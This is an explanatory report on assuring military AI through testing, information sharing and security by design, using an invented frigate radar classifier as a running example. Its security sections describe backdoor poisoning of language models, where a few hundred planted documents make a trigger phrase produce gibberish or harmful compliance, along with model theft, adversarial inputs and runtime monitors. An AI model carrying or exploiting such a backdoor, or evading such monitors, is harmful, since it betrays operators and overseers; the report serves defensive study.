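# Testing, information sharing and security by design in the assurance of military AI

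## What assurance means and where the three practices act

Assurance of military AI is the work of giving decision-makers justified confidence that a system will behave as intended in its intended use. They include the officials who buy the system, the authority that approves it for service and the commander who must decide whether to act on its output. Armed forces rely on three practices to earn that confidence. Test and evaluation (T&E) means gathering data on a system's behavior under stated conditions and judging that behavior against stated criteria. Information sharing means passing knowledge of a system's design, test results, flaws and failures to others who need it. Security by design means building protection against attack and tampering into a system's data, model, software and permissions from the start.

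*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organizations that serve it, sets two limits on assurance. Confidence in a system holds only while the system operates within its defined scope, and it concerns only unacceptable risk, because no system is free of all risk.

### The assurance case

An assurance case lays out the grounds for confidence in a system so that others can check them. It consists of claims about the system, the evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two.

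In an invented example, a frigate carries software that sorts radar contacts into airliners, military aircraft, drones and birds. The claim might be that, within 150 kilometers of the ship, the software mislabels fewer than one airliner in 1,000 as a military aircraft. The evidence might be 3,000 airliner tracks from sea trials without a single such mistake. If the true error rate were one in 1,000, a run that long without a mistake would occur only about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power of 3,000), so the figures support the claim fairly well, provided that the tracks are independent and resemble those the ship will meet. The argument has to establish both of these conditions. If the trials team recorded every track over the North Sea in summer and the frigate then sails to the Persian Gulf, where the air traffic is different and somebody may be jamming the radar, the evidence no longer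 supports the claim, even though it is still valid for the conditions of the trials.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) identifies the argument connecting evidence to claims as the weak part of assurance for the newest systems. It notes that without this argument, claims and evidence look like assurance even though nobody has examined whether the evidence supports the claims. The paper also distinguishes testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which applies judgment to the data, and from the decision to field, which weighs that judgment against operational need, cost and schedule. An authority outside the test organization usually makes the fielding decision. A service can therefore act properly in fielding a system with a poor test report, as long as whoever approves it knows what the report contains.

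The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* guidance lists understanding and improving a system among the purposes of T&E, along with assuring that it is safe and fit for purpose. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check specifications. Operational tests put a near-final system in front of real users under realistic conditions, to judge whether it is fit for its mission. The US Air Force long treated these as separate phases. An aircraft that failed its operational test went back to developmental testing, and one that passed went to the squadrons. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) concluded that this arrangement, which had worked for most Air Force weapons for 70 years, fails for AI because AI models need testing and retraining for as long as they are in use.

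### The life cycle

A system's life cycle runs from requirement through data, training, integration, fielding and updates to retirement. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets duties for nearly all of these stages. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. The duties therefore describe what British forces should do, but are not evidence that they do it.

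At the requirement stage there is no system to run yet, but testers can make sure that each requirement comes with a way to demonstrate it and a meaningful measure of acceptable performance. Project staff write down the operating envelope, which is the set of tasks, conditions and limits within which the authority will approve the system for use (British documents call it the operational design domain). Security staff work out how an enemy might interfere with the system. Contract terms also matter at this stage, because a buyer who does not secure access to the supplier's data and algorithms at the outset may not get it later.

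Data come next. In learned software, they determine much of what a programmer's instructions determine in other software. The ministry requires separate sets for training the model, for testing it during development and for verification by an independent team, because a model can score well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones. Developers must also record the data's history from collection to use. For the frigate, later users can check that record to see which seas and which radars the tracks represent. The record also makes it harder for an adversary to insert false tracks, an attack called data poisoning.

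After a model is trained, testers try it throughout its operating envelope, at the edges and beyond them, where it must at least behave safely. The developers have to disclose its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses when they hand it over. Security can limit this disclosure, because a model trained on classified data takes at least the same classification, and some of the people who most need to know about its flaws may lack the clearance.

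Integration connects the model to radars, displays and perhaps weapons. Testers must then account for every difference between their test environment and the final one, and security engineers decide what the software may read, change or command. Kapusta and colleagues describe how this goes wrong when specialists keep to their own checklists. A penetration-testing team looks for familiar weaknesses in the application, and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Both find the system acceptable without asking whether a doctored sensor feed could make the robot move dangerously.

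Once a system is fielded, the ministry requires units to monitor its performance and its surroundings, in case conditions have moved outside the envelope. Operators' reports become a main source of information, but they help only if they reach the developers and the other units using the same software. Kapusta and colleagues count this work as part of assurance. They divide the process into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it, and a finding in service can send a system back to an earlier phase.

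Much of the earlier assurance work has to be revisited after an update. A retrained classifier may learn to recognize a new drone but become worse at recognizing an old one, so testers repeat the earlier tests alongside the new ones, and configuration control ensures that each ship runs the version that passed. Retraining also depends on examples of the system's errors. The National Academies committee warned that many forward units will lack the bandwidth to send such data home, especially in a crisis or a war.

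Retirement gets the least attention of any stage. *Principles into Practice*, a guide made with the British defense laboratory Dstl, lists decommissioning as a stage, with the aim of preventing residual risks. The ministry's security rules also cover disposal. Old test records remain useful if somebody wants to reuse the model. The ministry allows reuse only when the person who owns the risk has enough information to understand that risk.

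### What "as intended" can mean

A system can meet its specification, serve its commander's intent or stay within the law without doing the other two. Engineers capture part of this difference by distinguishing verification (did we build it right?) from validation (did we build the right thing?). The frigate's classifier could stay under its error limit and still fail the captain by marking half of all contacts "unknown" just when the captain needs an answer.

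Intent is harder to test than a specification because much of it goes unstated. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, a system proposes two reassignments of units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts behavior by type would put both under "unit reassignment" and might examine only the harmless one. In another scenario, a system reorders priorities across several levels of command. Its output would look the same whether it had responded to fresh intelligence or misinterpreted the commander's intent.

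The law also places duties on people and states. The ministry requires project teams to take legal advice, including on the law of armed conflict, at the beginning and again at any relevant stage. Even with an error rate of one in 1,000, whether a crew may lawfully fire on the classifier's label alone also depends on what else they know and could check.

In June 2026 President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in national security and directs US agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable by design. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, such as an ordinary day inside the classifier's envelope. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance as circumstances vary, including outside the intended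 conditions, as when heavy rain or jamming clutters the radar picture. Steerability means that people can shape the system's internal behavior so that it pursues the objectives they give it. Controllability means that they can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action, for instance by switching the classifier off after noticing a run of bad labels.

The definitions include no thresholds, so a program office still has to decide how robust a system must be. The four properties also do not guarantee lawfulness, which the White House lists as a separate requirement. An operator could still direct a perfectly steerable system toward an unlawful objective.

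### Three kinds of system

How far anyone can establish these properties depends on the kind of system. A narrow recognizer, such as the radar classifier, does one task, and everybody agrees on what counts as an error. People can usually find out afterwards what each contact was and count the errors, though this may be expensive and rare cases may never appear in the trials.

Language models belong to a different class, which the Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) calls foundation models. These are general-purpose systems that developers can adapt to many uses, including military ones. A headquarters might use one for decision support, to summarize intelligence reports or draft courses of action. Testers often have no single right answer to score such output against. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that credible but incorrect text may mislead operators into poor decisions.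 *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that a human formally authorizes the use of force, but by then the software has already shaped how the decision is framed. Assurance here has to cover the staff officer as well as the model, including automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and keeping memory. Richard and colleagues distinguish three levels: the model, which reasons and selects actions; the agent, which is the model plus its memory, tools and control loop; and the deployed system, in which several agents work with human operators inside an organization. Good results at one level do not necessarily carry over to the next. Their example is an agent that maintains the picture of ships and aircraft around a naval task group. It chooses which sensors to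 query and passes the picture from one watch to the next, including both observations and its own inferences from them, without marking which are which. After a week, the agent is working from a memory that did not exist when it was tested. This is drift, a change in performance or behavior after testing. Because nobody has changed the software, no rule requires a new test.

Richard and colleagues reasoned from published test practices and the known properties of agents, and ran no experiments on fielded systems. The matter is still pressing. They report that in June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a program whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

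### Why learned software is harder to assure

In software that people write, engineers can trace a requirement through more detailed requirements to the code and its tests, and back. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that in machine learning this tracing often fails at the level of detailed requirements. The frigate's classifier, for example, identifies airliners using a large set of numbers adjusted in training, rather than a rule written in its code. An engineer cannot tell from reading those numbers what the model will do with the next track.

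*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists three difficulties that regulations for older, rule-based autonomous weapons did not anticipate: opaque decision processes, behavior that shifts with new inputs, and performance that degrades after deployment. Kapusta and colleagues add that small changes in an input can produce chaotic changes in the output. The Pentagon's developmental-test office concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively and that the methods for doing so are still emerging.

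Nobody can test a large conventional program exhaustively, although Kapusta and colleagues write as though one could, so the contrast with learned models is easy to overstate. Testers of conventional software do have a fair basis for sorting inputs into classes that should behave alike and trying a few from each. With a learned model, two tracks that look the same to an engineer may get different labels. In some cases, the ministry also allows a more modest standard, which is that the AI carries no greater risk than the person or machine it replaces. To use this standard, a force needs to know how often its people get the same task wrong.

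### Crises, and the positions in dispute

All of this matters more in a crisis, when states confront each other with little time and one side may mistake an error for an attack. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, observes that other states see a technical failure as an action by a military platform. If the frigate's classifier mislabels a patrol aircraft and the crew fires, the other government sees the missile but has no access to the software. It may have to choose a response before anyone aboard the frigate has worked out what happened.

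Time also limits how much checking people can do. When the Carnegie Endowment (2024) ran a simulated Taiwan crisis and offered its experts a hypothetical AI assistant, they immediately wanted to know more about the system behind it and to weigh its advice against that of the human experts in the room. The exercise cannot show how they would have used a real assistant, but assurance should answer such questions about a system before a crisis begins.

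There are five competing positions on how to assure military AI. Advocates of testing hold that confidence should rest on evidence from every stage of a system's life. The U.S. Department of Defense has issued guidance for this work in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and, for operational tests, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Advocates of security by design reply that a test result means little if an adversary can alter the data or the model behind it. Advocates of information sharing hold that flaws persist when developers, testers and users keep their knowledge to themselves. Some would extend the sharing to rival states, as in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which American, Indian, European and Chinese experts drew up. Advocates of fielding quickly believe that forces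 learn more from using a system than from testing it first, and that delay is also dangerous. Skeptics hold that these practices cannot justify confidence in some systems and uses. The UK Ministry of Defence partly agrees, and forbids adopting AI in applications where the gaps in assurance leave too much risk.

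## The case for testing throughout a system's life

Engineers cannot tell what a learned model will do by reading it, so advocates of testing want confidence in the frigate's classifier to rest on its observed performance on a large number of tracks. They want someone other than the developer to judge the results, because developers adjust a model until its scores look good and then have an interest in selling it. They also want observation to continue for as long as the system is in service.

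Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI center from 2018 to 2020, gives a practical version of this argument in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The services used to upgrade software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for a full series of tests on each block. AI updates may arrive within hours or days, so testing can no longer be "one and done". Shanahan also thinks cutting testing short to stay ahead of China is risky, because forces would then discover the faults in battle, against an enemy trying to exploit them.

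Three US Department of Defense documents turn the argument into procedure. The manual for operational tests took effect in December 2024 and is binding on the services' test organizations. The department's director of operational test and evaluation, whose office the Pentagon has since cut, issued it. The department's guidebook on AI and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offer advice, mainly to government teams testing systems still in development.

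### Four kinds of test

The Pentagon's AI office distinguishes tests of the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people who use it, and the whole system under realistic mission conditions.

The validity of a test of the model alone depends on which data the developers have seen. The US Department of Defense manual, like the British rules, separates the data for training, development and independent testing. Government testers share one test set with the developers and withhold a second, which shares no examples with the other data. This independent set must represent real operations and include both familiar and new kinds of input. The secrecy is necessary because a team that repeatedly chooses the version with the best score on a known set will partly be choosing versions that happen to suit that set. Civilian testers have adopted the same precaution. Kelley (2026) reported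 in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the US standards institute will grade models on data that it alone provides.

Testers also have to choose the right score. In an example from the U.S. Department of Defense guidebook, a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack is 99.99999% accurate but useless. The frigate has a milder but still serious version of this problem. Suppose it meets 10,000 contacts, of which 100 are military aircraft. The classifier labels 90 of the 100 correctly, but also labels 99 of the other 9,900 contacts as military. Its accuracy is 98.9%, and its recall, the share of real military aircraft that it finds, is 90%. But its precision, the share of its "military" labels that are right, is only 48% (90 out of 189), so a captain who believed every such label would be wrong more than half the time. Testers therefore need to ask crews whether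 missing a military aircraft or mislabeling another contact as military does more harm, preferably before developers train the model to maximize a score that weights both errors equally.

A model that tests well by itself may perform worse once it is integrated into a larger system. Engineers often have to compress a model to fit a ship's computers, which can change its output, as can late radar data. The AI office recommends adding components step by step and testing after each step, so that testers can tell which addition caused a fault. Some suppliers do not let the government query the model by itself. Testers then have only the whole system's behavior in which to look for failures typical of learned models, such as a large change in output after a tiny change in input.

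Tests of people with the system measure whether users can predict what it will do, including when it leaves its operating envelope, and whether they notice unexpected behavior in time to prevent harm. For the frigate, testers could show a crew a series of wrong labels and record how long the crew takes to stop relying on them. The AI office considers trust well calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its performance warrants. It wants these tests to use representative service members instead of engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews, who would make the system look easier to use than it is. It also wants tests of how well a system explains itself and what unplanned behavior emerges when people and machines work together, but concedes that no ready-made measures exist for either.

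An operational test puts these parts together. The frigate would sail with an ordinary crew while other ships and aircraft played the enemy, and testers would judge whether the ship did its mission better with the classifier. Such a test can expose problems that no earlier one could, such as a crew muting the alerts because they interrupt more urgent work. The U.S. Department of Defense manual also requires testers to attack the AI itself in the associated survivability tests, including by poisoning its data, disguising inputs to deceive it, and querying it to extract what it has learned.

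Operational tests are the most accurate and the most expensive, so testers can use them to examine only a small number of situations. Cheaper tests are less realistic but cover far more situations. Advocates conclude that a program needs both, in amounts that depend on the risk. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the think tank CNAS, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon could get bogged down if it tested personnel administration software by the same criteria as a weapon.

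### How testers choose cases

The Department of Defense estimates in its guidebook on autonomous systems that weather, terrain, background traffic, friendly units and enemy actions can combine in billions to trillions of ways. Testers cannot run every combination, so they need ways to choose which ones to test.

Testers can divide the inputs into groups, such as airliners at cruising height, airliners climbing out of an airport and patrol aircraft, and test a sample from each. They then add boundary values, because software often fails where one rule stops applying and another starts. If the approved range ends at 150 kilometers, for example, they test contacts at 149, 150 and 151 kilometers.

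Combinatorial testing looks for faults that appear only when certain conditions occur together. Ten factors with three settings each produce 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen tests are enough to pair every setting of each factor with every setting of every other factor at least once. Those tests would catch a fault that occurs whenever heavy rain coincides with a low-flying target, though they could easily miss one that also requires a particular radar mode and a nearby coastline.

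In a designed experiment, testers vary several factors at once according to a plan, which lets them separate the effect of each factor with few trials. They then estimate performance between the points they tested. If a classifier does well at 50 and 100 kilometers, they infer that it will do about as well at 75.

The U.S. Department of Defense guidebook explains why testers can infer less about untested conditions from tests of a learned model than from tests of an aircraft. An aircraft's behavior changes smoothly over most of its envelope, and testers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a learned model's behavior will change abruptly, and its failures may be scattered throughout the envelope instead of at the edges. Designed experiments therefore tend to make such a system look more predictable than it is and to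 miss its worst behavior.

The department responds by measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Designed experiments can still estimate the average. To find the worst cases, testers use adversarial search, in which the result of each test determines the next. If the classifier's confidence drops when an airliner turns, the next tests use sharper turns, then sharper turns in rain, until one produces a wrong label or time runs out. Fuzz testing feeds the system random and unexpected inputs. In differential testing, testers give the same input to similar programs and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault.

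In red-team exercises, people play the attacker and use whatever they know about the system. A red team might look for a flight path and a transponder code that make a classifier mistake a patrol aircraft for an airliner. Because the team searches for failures, its success rate is a poor estimate of how often the classifier fails on ordinary traffic. A low average error rate is also poor evidence of safety against an enemy who has found one of those failures and can repeat it at will. An approving authority therefore needs both figures and should not average them.

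Formal methods can sometimes supplement these tests by proving mathematically that a model's output stays within certain limits for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody tested. This work requires skills that many test teams lack, and a proof covers only the property that the analysts specified. A requirement that a system not alarm another government, for example, would be hard to specify mathematically. The test methods also have preconditions, eight by one count, and skeptics doubt that the newest systems meet them.

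### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of trials and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials. If the true rate were any higher, a run of that length would have included at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n.

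Showing that a system fails less than once in 100 trials therefore takes 299 trials without a failure. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes 2,995. If one failure occurs, the 1-in-100 claim needs 473 trials in total, and with two failures it needs 628. Testers should set the plan in advance, because a team that keeps adding trials until the figures look acceptable will approve bad systems more often than the stated 5%.

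Independence is usually the weak point. Imagine that a team runs 300 trials over 30 days, ten a day. The weather, the crew and the condition of the radar stay much the same within a day, so that results from the same day have a correlation of 0.5. To find out what such trials are worth, statisticians divide their number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in a group and ρ is the correlation within it. Here the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, and the 300 trials are worth about 55 independent ones. If all of them are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5.3% instead of 1%. (The correction is approximate when failures are rare.)

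More trials on the same days would help little, because 30 days at this correlation can never provide more information than 60 independent trials, however many trials the team runs. Testing on more days, in other seas and with other crews, would help far more. A test without failures also provides no evidence about the correlation, because there are no failures that could cluster. Testers have to estimate the correlation from earlier versions or similar systems, and if their estimate is too low, they can overstate the strength of the evidence.

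The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the trials, so the U.S. Department of Defense manual requires testers to define what makes a test adequate. It suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they resemble the system's operating environment.

### Simulation and live trials

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, and the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems envisages running trillions of scenarios on powerful computers. The results are useful only if the simulation resembles the real world in the ways that affect how the software behaves.

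The dogfighting program of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, illustrates the problem. In the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, an AI from the company Heron Systems fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator and won all five fights. By the formula above, five wins out of five are compatible with a loss rate of up to 45%, and the fights were hardly independent, since the same pilot flew them all. The simulated fights also didn't test whether a pilot aboard would leave the AI on. When DARPA moved the work to a real aircraft with a safety pilot, Wallin told the Air & Space Forces Magazine, many of the novel maneuvers that had excited the team in simulation led the pilots to switch the AI off.

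DARPA reported in 2024 that AI had flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, on 21 test flights, during which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. By September 2023 the aircraft could fly mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 without the safety pilots having to take over. The trials support the case for repeated testing because the team found and fixed problems before anybody depended on the system. They do not establish a failure rate, because 21 flights would be few even for a finished product, and these covered a series of different versions.

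Wallin concludes that operators should join early in development, well before the operational test. The autonomy guidebook describes a cycle of tests that applies a similar lesson. Testers start with single components, such as a camera and the software that detects targets in its images, and run them through large numbers of fast, simplified simulations. They set aside the conditions in which the component always succeeds or always fails, since more tests there would teach them little. They test the remaining conditions in slower, more realistic trials, which may combine a real vehicle with simulated threats. If the realistic results contradict the simulated ones, testers look for the error in the simulation, correct it and run the large batch again. Once the two agree, they add more components or harder missions and repeat the cycle.

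Validation, in which testers check a simulation against reality, is the weakest part of this scheme. A learned model may rely on features of the data that no human would notice and no programmer thought to simulate, such as a faint pattern in radar noise. Small errors in the timing of sensor signals can also change its behavior. The U.S. Department of Defense guidebook recommends running the system's actual software in the simulator, which is possible only if the government has bought the rights to it. Even then, live tests cover only a small part of the simulated conditions. The department acknowledges that its methods cannot validate the simulation where no live data exist and behavior may change abruptly. Those conditions are likely to include dense enemy attacks, which forces most want to simulate because they cannot stage them.

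One response is to limit what the system can do when it errs. Under runtime assurance, a simpler program monitors the autonomous system and intervenes when that system is about to break a safety rule or a rule of engagement. Testers can examine the monitor more thoroughly than the learned model, and can then accept weaker evidence about the model. The method works best for limits that a simple program can check, such as a minimum distance from other aircraft. It would not help the frigate much, because a monitor that reliably spotted mislabeled airliners would have to classify aircraft better than the system it monitors.

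### Scarce data on enemy targets

A common objection is that armed forces lack realistic data on the targets that matter most. A navy can record thousands of airliners on radar, but an adversary keeps its newest aircraft away from foreign radars and saves some of its jamming techniques for war. On this view, testers will measure performance on the easy cases and guess at the rest.

Testers reply that they can extend scarce data with synthetic data, made by altering real recordings, blending several of them or generating new ones in a simulator. The U.S. Department of Defense guidebook suggests checking the synthetic data by applying principal components analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a dataset, to the real and the synthetic data separately. Very different patterns point to a flaw in the synthetic data. Developers should also watch during training whether the model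 improves on synthetic examples but not on real ones, which would suggest that it is learning the quirks of the simulator.

These checks have a limit, as the guidebook also notes. A model trained on synthetic data will work in the field only if the correlations it uses in those data also hold there, and usually nobody knows beforehand which correlations these are. If the navy has 40 independent recordings of an enemy aircraft and the classifier labels all of them correctly, the sample-size formula still allows an error rate of up to 7.2% on that aircraft. A million correct labels on synthetic recordings would give a far lower bound, but only on the error rate in the simulator.

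The testers' better reply is that scarce data are a reason to restrict the system. An authority can approve the classifier for identifying airliners, where the evidence is strong, and leave the new enemy aircraft outside the operating envelope until better data arrive. The independent test set should therefore grow as intelligence and patrols supply new recordings. This answer is sound, but the restriction may exclude the use for which a navy bought the system, and a commander who faces the new aircraft will be tempted to use the classifier anyway.

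### Testing after fielding

The U.S. Department of Defense manual extends operational testing to systems already in service. Program managers must set criteria in advance for when new tests are needed, and the test strategy must include a plan to monitor changes in the design or the environment. This plan partly addresses drift, because a change in the environment can lead to a new test even if the software has not changed. Testers must also support ways to alert operators, disengage the AI or return to an earlier version when performance becomes a problem.

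To detect drift, analysts usually compare recent inputs with the data used in training and testing. If 5% of the contacts in the frigate's test data were slow and low-flying, but 30% of last month's were, the test results may no longer apply. This comparison is practical at sea because nobody has to know what each contact really was. It can raise a false alarm, since the classifier may still be accurate on the new traffic. It can also miss a real failure if an enemy learns to fool the classifier by imitating an airliner, because the inputs may look normal. Crews therefore still need to establish the true identity of some contacts and count the errors. Even comparing inputs may require recording equipment that no single mission needs, and designers are more likely to include it if testers ask for it early.

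Systems that continue to learn in service are even harder to test. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable until a mission requires the vehicle to cross bare earth. Such a system may also lose what it learned about rare but important situations as it adapts to common ones. Test results therefore describe the system only as it was when tested, and after it changes, testers have to recheck its worst-case performance as well as its average performance.

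Repeated testing is difficult during a war. Shanahan doubts that every update can go back to a central test facility "in the heat of war", and suggests that units might have their own members qualified to test AI. Those testers would be quicker and closer to the conditions that matter, but they would also answer to the commander who wants the update, which weakens the independence that the case for testing depends on. A central organization could preserve some of that independence by sending the unit withheld test data along with the update.

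### The call for a common evaluation harness

Continual testing by separate teams, each with its own tools, would be slow, and the results would be hard to compare. An evaluation harness is software that runs any model through the same tests under the same conditions and scores the results. In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies to propose one. The project, MYSTIC DEPOT, was also meant to produce benchmarks for government work, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026).

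The request covered much of what advocates of testing want. The harness had to run on unclassified, classified and isolated networks, test new models as they appeared and keep monitoring them. It also had to simulate poor communications and carry out automated red-team attacks, and the benchmarks had to be hard for developers to game. Peck, a correspondent for *Defense News*, quotes a further requirement to find out whether human-AI teams achieve "better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". This comparison could show that a model with excellent scores makes a headquarters' staff slower or less accurate.

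Companies had less than two weeks, until March 24, to respond. The agencies do not appear to have announced an award or published any results since. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon's AI office had already given Scale AI a one-year contract in February 2024 to develop a way of testing language models for military support tasks, such as organizing the findings of after-action reports. The Federation of American Scientists nevertheless finds, in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, that the department lacks standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses.

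Armed forces are meanwhile using language models. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon announced on August 31, 2026, that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Gemini on its department-wide portal for generative AI. The U.S. Department of Defense manual, as issued in 2024, does not apply to generative AI and leaves it for a later revision, once test procedures have matured. Other teams may well have tested these models before their release to the forces, but the manual's rules on withheld data and independent operational tests, which are the core of the testers' case, did not require it.

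## The case for building security in from the start

Independent tests on withheld data would have shown Central Command how often a model fails on inputs that testers chose, but security engineers worry more about inputs that an enemy chooses. An enemy who wants the frigate's classifier to label a patrol aircraft as an airliner needs only one flight profile that works, and may have years to look for it. Engineers therefore expect some attack to succeed, and try to limit what an attacker can reach and what a compromised model can do.

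An attacker who can make more attempts is more likely to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who can make 10 attempts succeeds at least once about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99^10), while one who can make 300 succeeds about 95% of the time. A design that limits attempts, and logs them so that somebody can respond, can therefore make a system safer without changing the model. Adding barriers also helps, as long as they fail independently. Three barriers that each stop 90% of attacks together let through one in 1,000, but if the same attacks get past all three, they let through one in ten. Engineers therefore gain little by having copies of one language model check each other's work.

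Many useful barriers are not specific to AI. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns that ordinary attacks on software and networks may pose an even larger risk than attacks aimed at the model. It recommends zero trust, which requires users, devices and programs to prove their identity and permissions even inside the network. It also recommends isolation, which divides the network into segments so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the rest.

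### Poisoned training data

An attack can begin before the model exists, if an adversary inserts or alters training examples. The most worrying result is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the input. The National Academies committee considers it intractable to test for all possible triggers. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 4,000 years.

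Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much training data an attacker would have to control. Earlier work had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model in the study would have meant about 155,000 documents of the kind the team used. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. These documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

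One hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough for models of every size tested, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. An increase of 50 indicates noticeably garbled text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

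Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a purpose. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused, and phrases that looked like the trigger did not activate it. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly.

The experiments give reason to doubt that a larger dataset will dilute the effect of poisoned documents. However, producing gibberish is a crude form of sabotage, 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the experiments do not show that an attacker could get the documents past a developer's filters. Armed forces have particular reason to worry about fine-tuning data, because outside contractors often gather it and an adversary might infiltrate them.

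Developers can guard against poisoned data by keeping a provenance record, a history of the data that British rules already require. They can add a cryptographic hash, a short code that reveals any later change to the data. These records let developers reject data of unknown origin and, if they discover poisoned data, find every model trained on it. But a company that trains a language model on much of the public web cannot establish the history of every page.

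Provenance records also cannot show that genuine data are representative. An enemy air force could fly its patrol aircraft along airliner routes whenever it knows the frigate is recording, and the navy would then train its classifier on authentic but misleading tracks. Retraining on data from operations increases this danger because an adversary influences those data. Separating the training data from operational networks reduces the danger but makes it harder to update a model quickly when conditions change.

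### Tampered components and stolen models

Most military developers start from a pretrained model and add open-source software, and an adversary may have altered either. Some file formats for models can carry hidden code that runs when a computer opens the file.

A bill of materials for AI lists what a system contains, so that its owner can check the parts. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, proposes one for the US services, with seven elements:

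- a description of the model, including its origin, performance and known biases
- a description of the training and test data, including known gaps
- the full history of how developers trained the model
- the pretrained components, with their origins and licenses
- the software libraries that the system needs
- the results of adversarial security tests
- the government's legal rights to each component

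The document would go with the model whenever one service passes it to another. If researchers found a flaw in a widely used pretrained model, the navy could then look up which ships carry that model instead of asking every supplier. The Pentagon has adopted a small part of this idea. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that an instruction in force since September 8 requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software.

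A list of components does not show that they are safe. It could correctly name a dataset without revealing the 250 poisoned documents in it. Digital signatures help confirm that the files on the ship match the list, but they cannot reveal tampering before the supplier signed. The list would also help an attacker decide where to look for weaknesses, so it must be protected too.

Theft of a model is dangerous mainly because the thief can then test attacks on it without limit. Someone with a copy of the frigate's classifier can try millions of flight profiles on it without sending an aircraft near the ship. Thieves may break into the developer's network, recover a model from a captured drone, or query a model enough times to build an imitation from its outputs. Engineers respond with encryption, strict controls on access to the model's files, and limits on the rate of queries.

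These measures matter less if attackers can get a close substitute for the model, because attacks that work on one model often work on another. The National Academies committee thought that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems, but it acknowledged this exception. The exception has become more important since 2023, because the Pentagon now offers its staff Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and anyone can practice attacks on the public versions. The military versions may differ, but an attacker can still learn something useful from the public ones.

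### Deceptive inputs to sensors

Once a system is in the field, an adversary can attack it without altering its software. The National Academies committee cites a demonstration in which small changes to a stop sign led an image classifier to label it as a speed limit sign. Camouflage and decoys can exploit the same weakness, and encryption cannot protect the physical surroundings that a ship's sensors observe.

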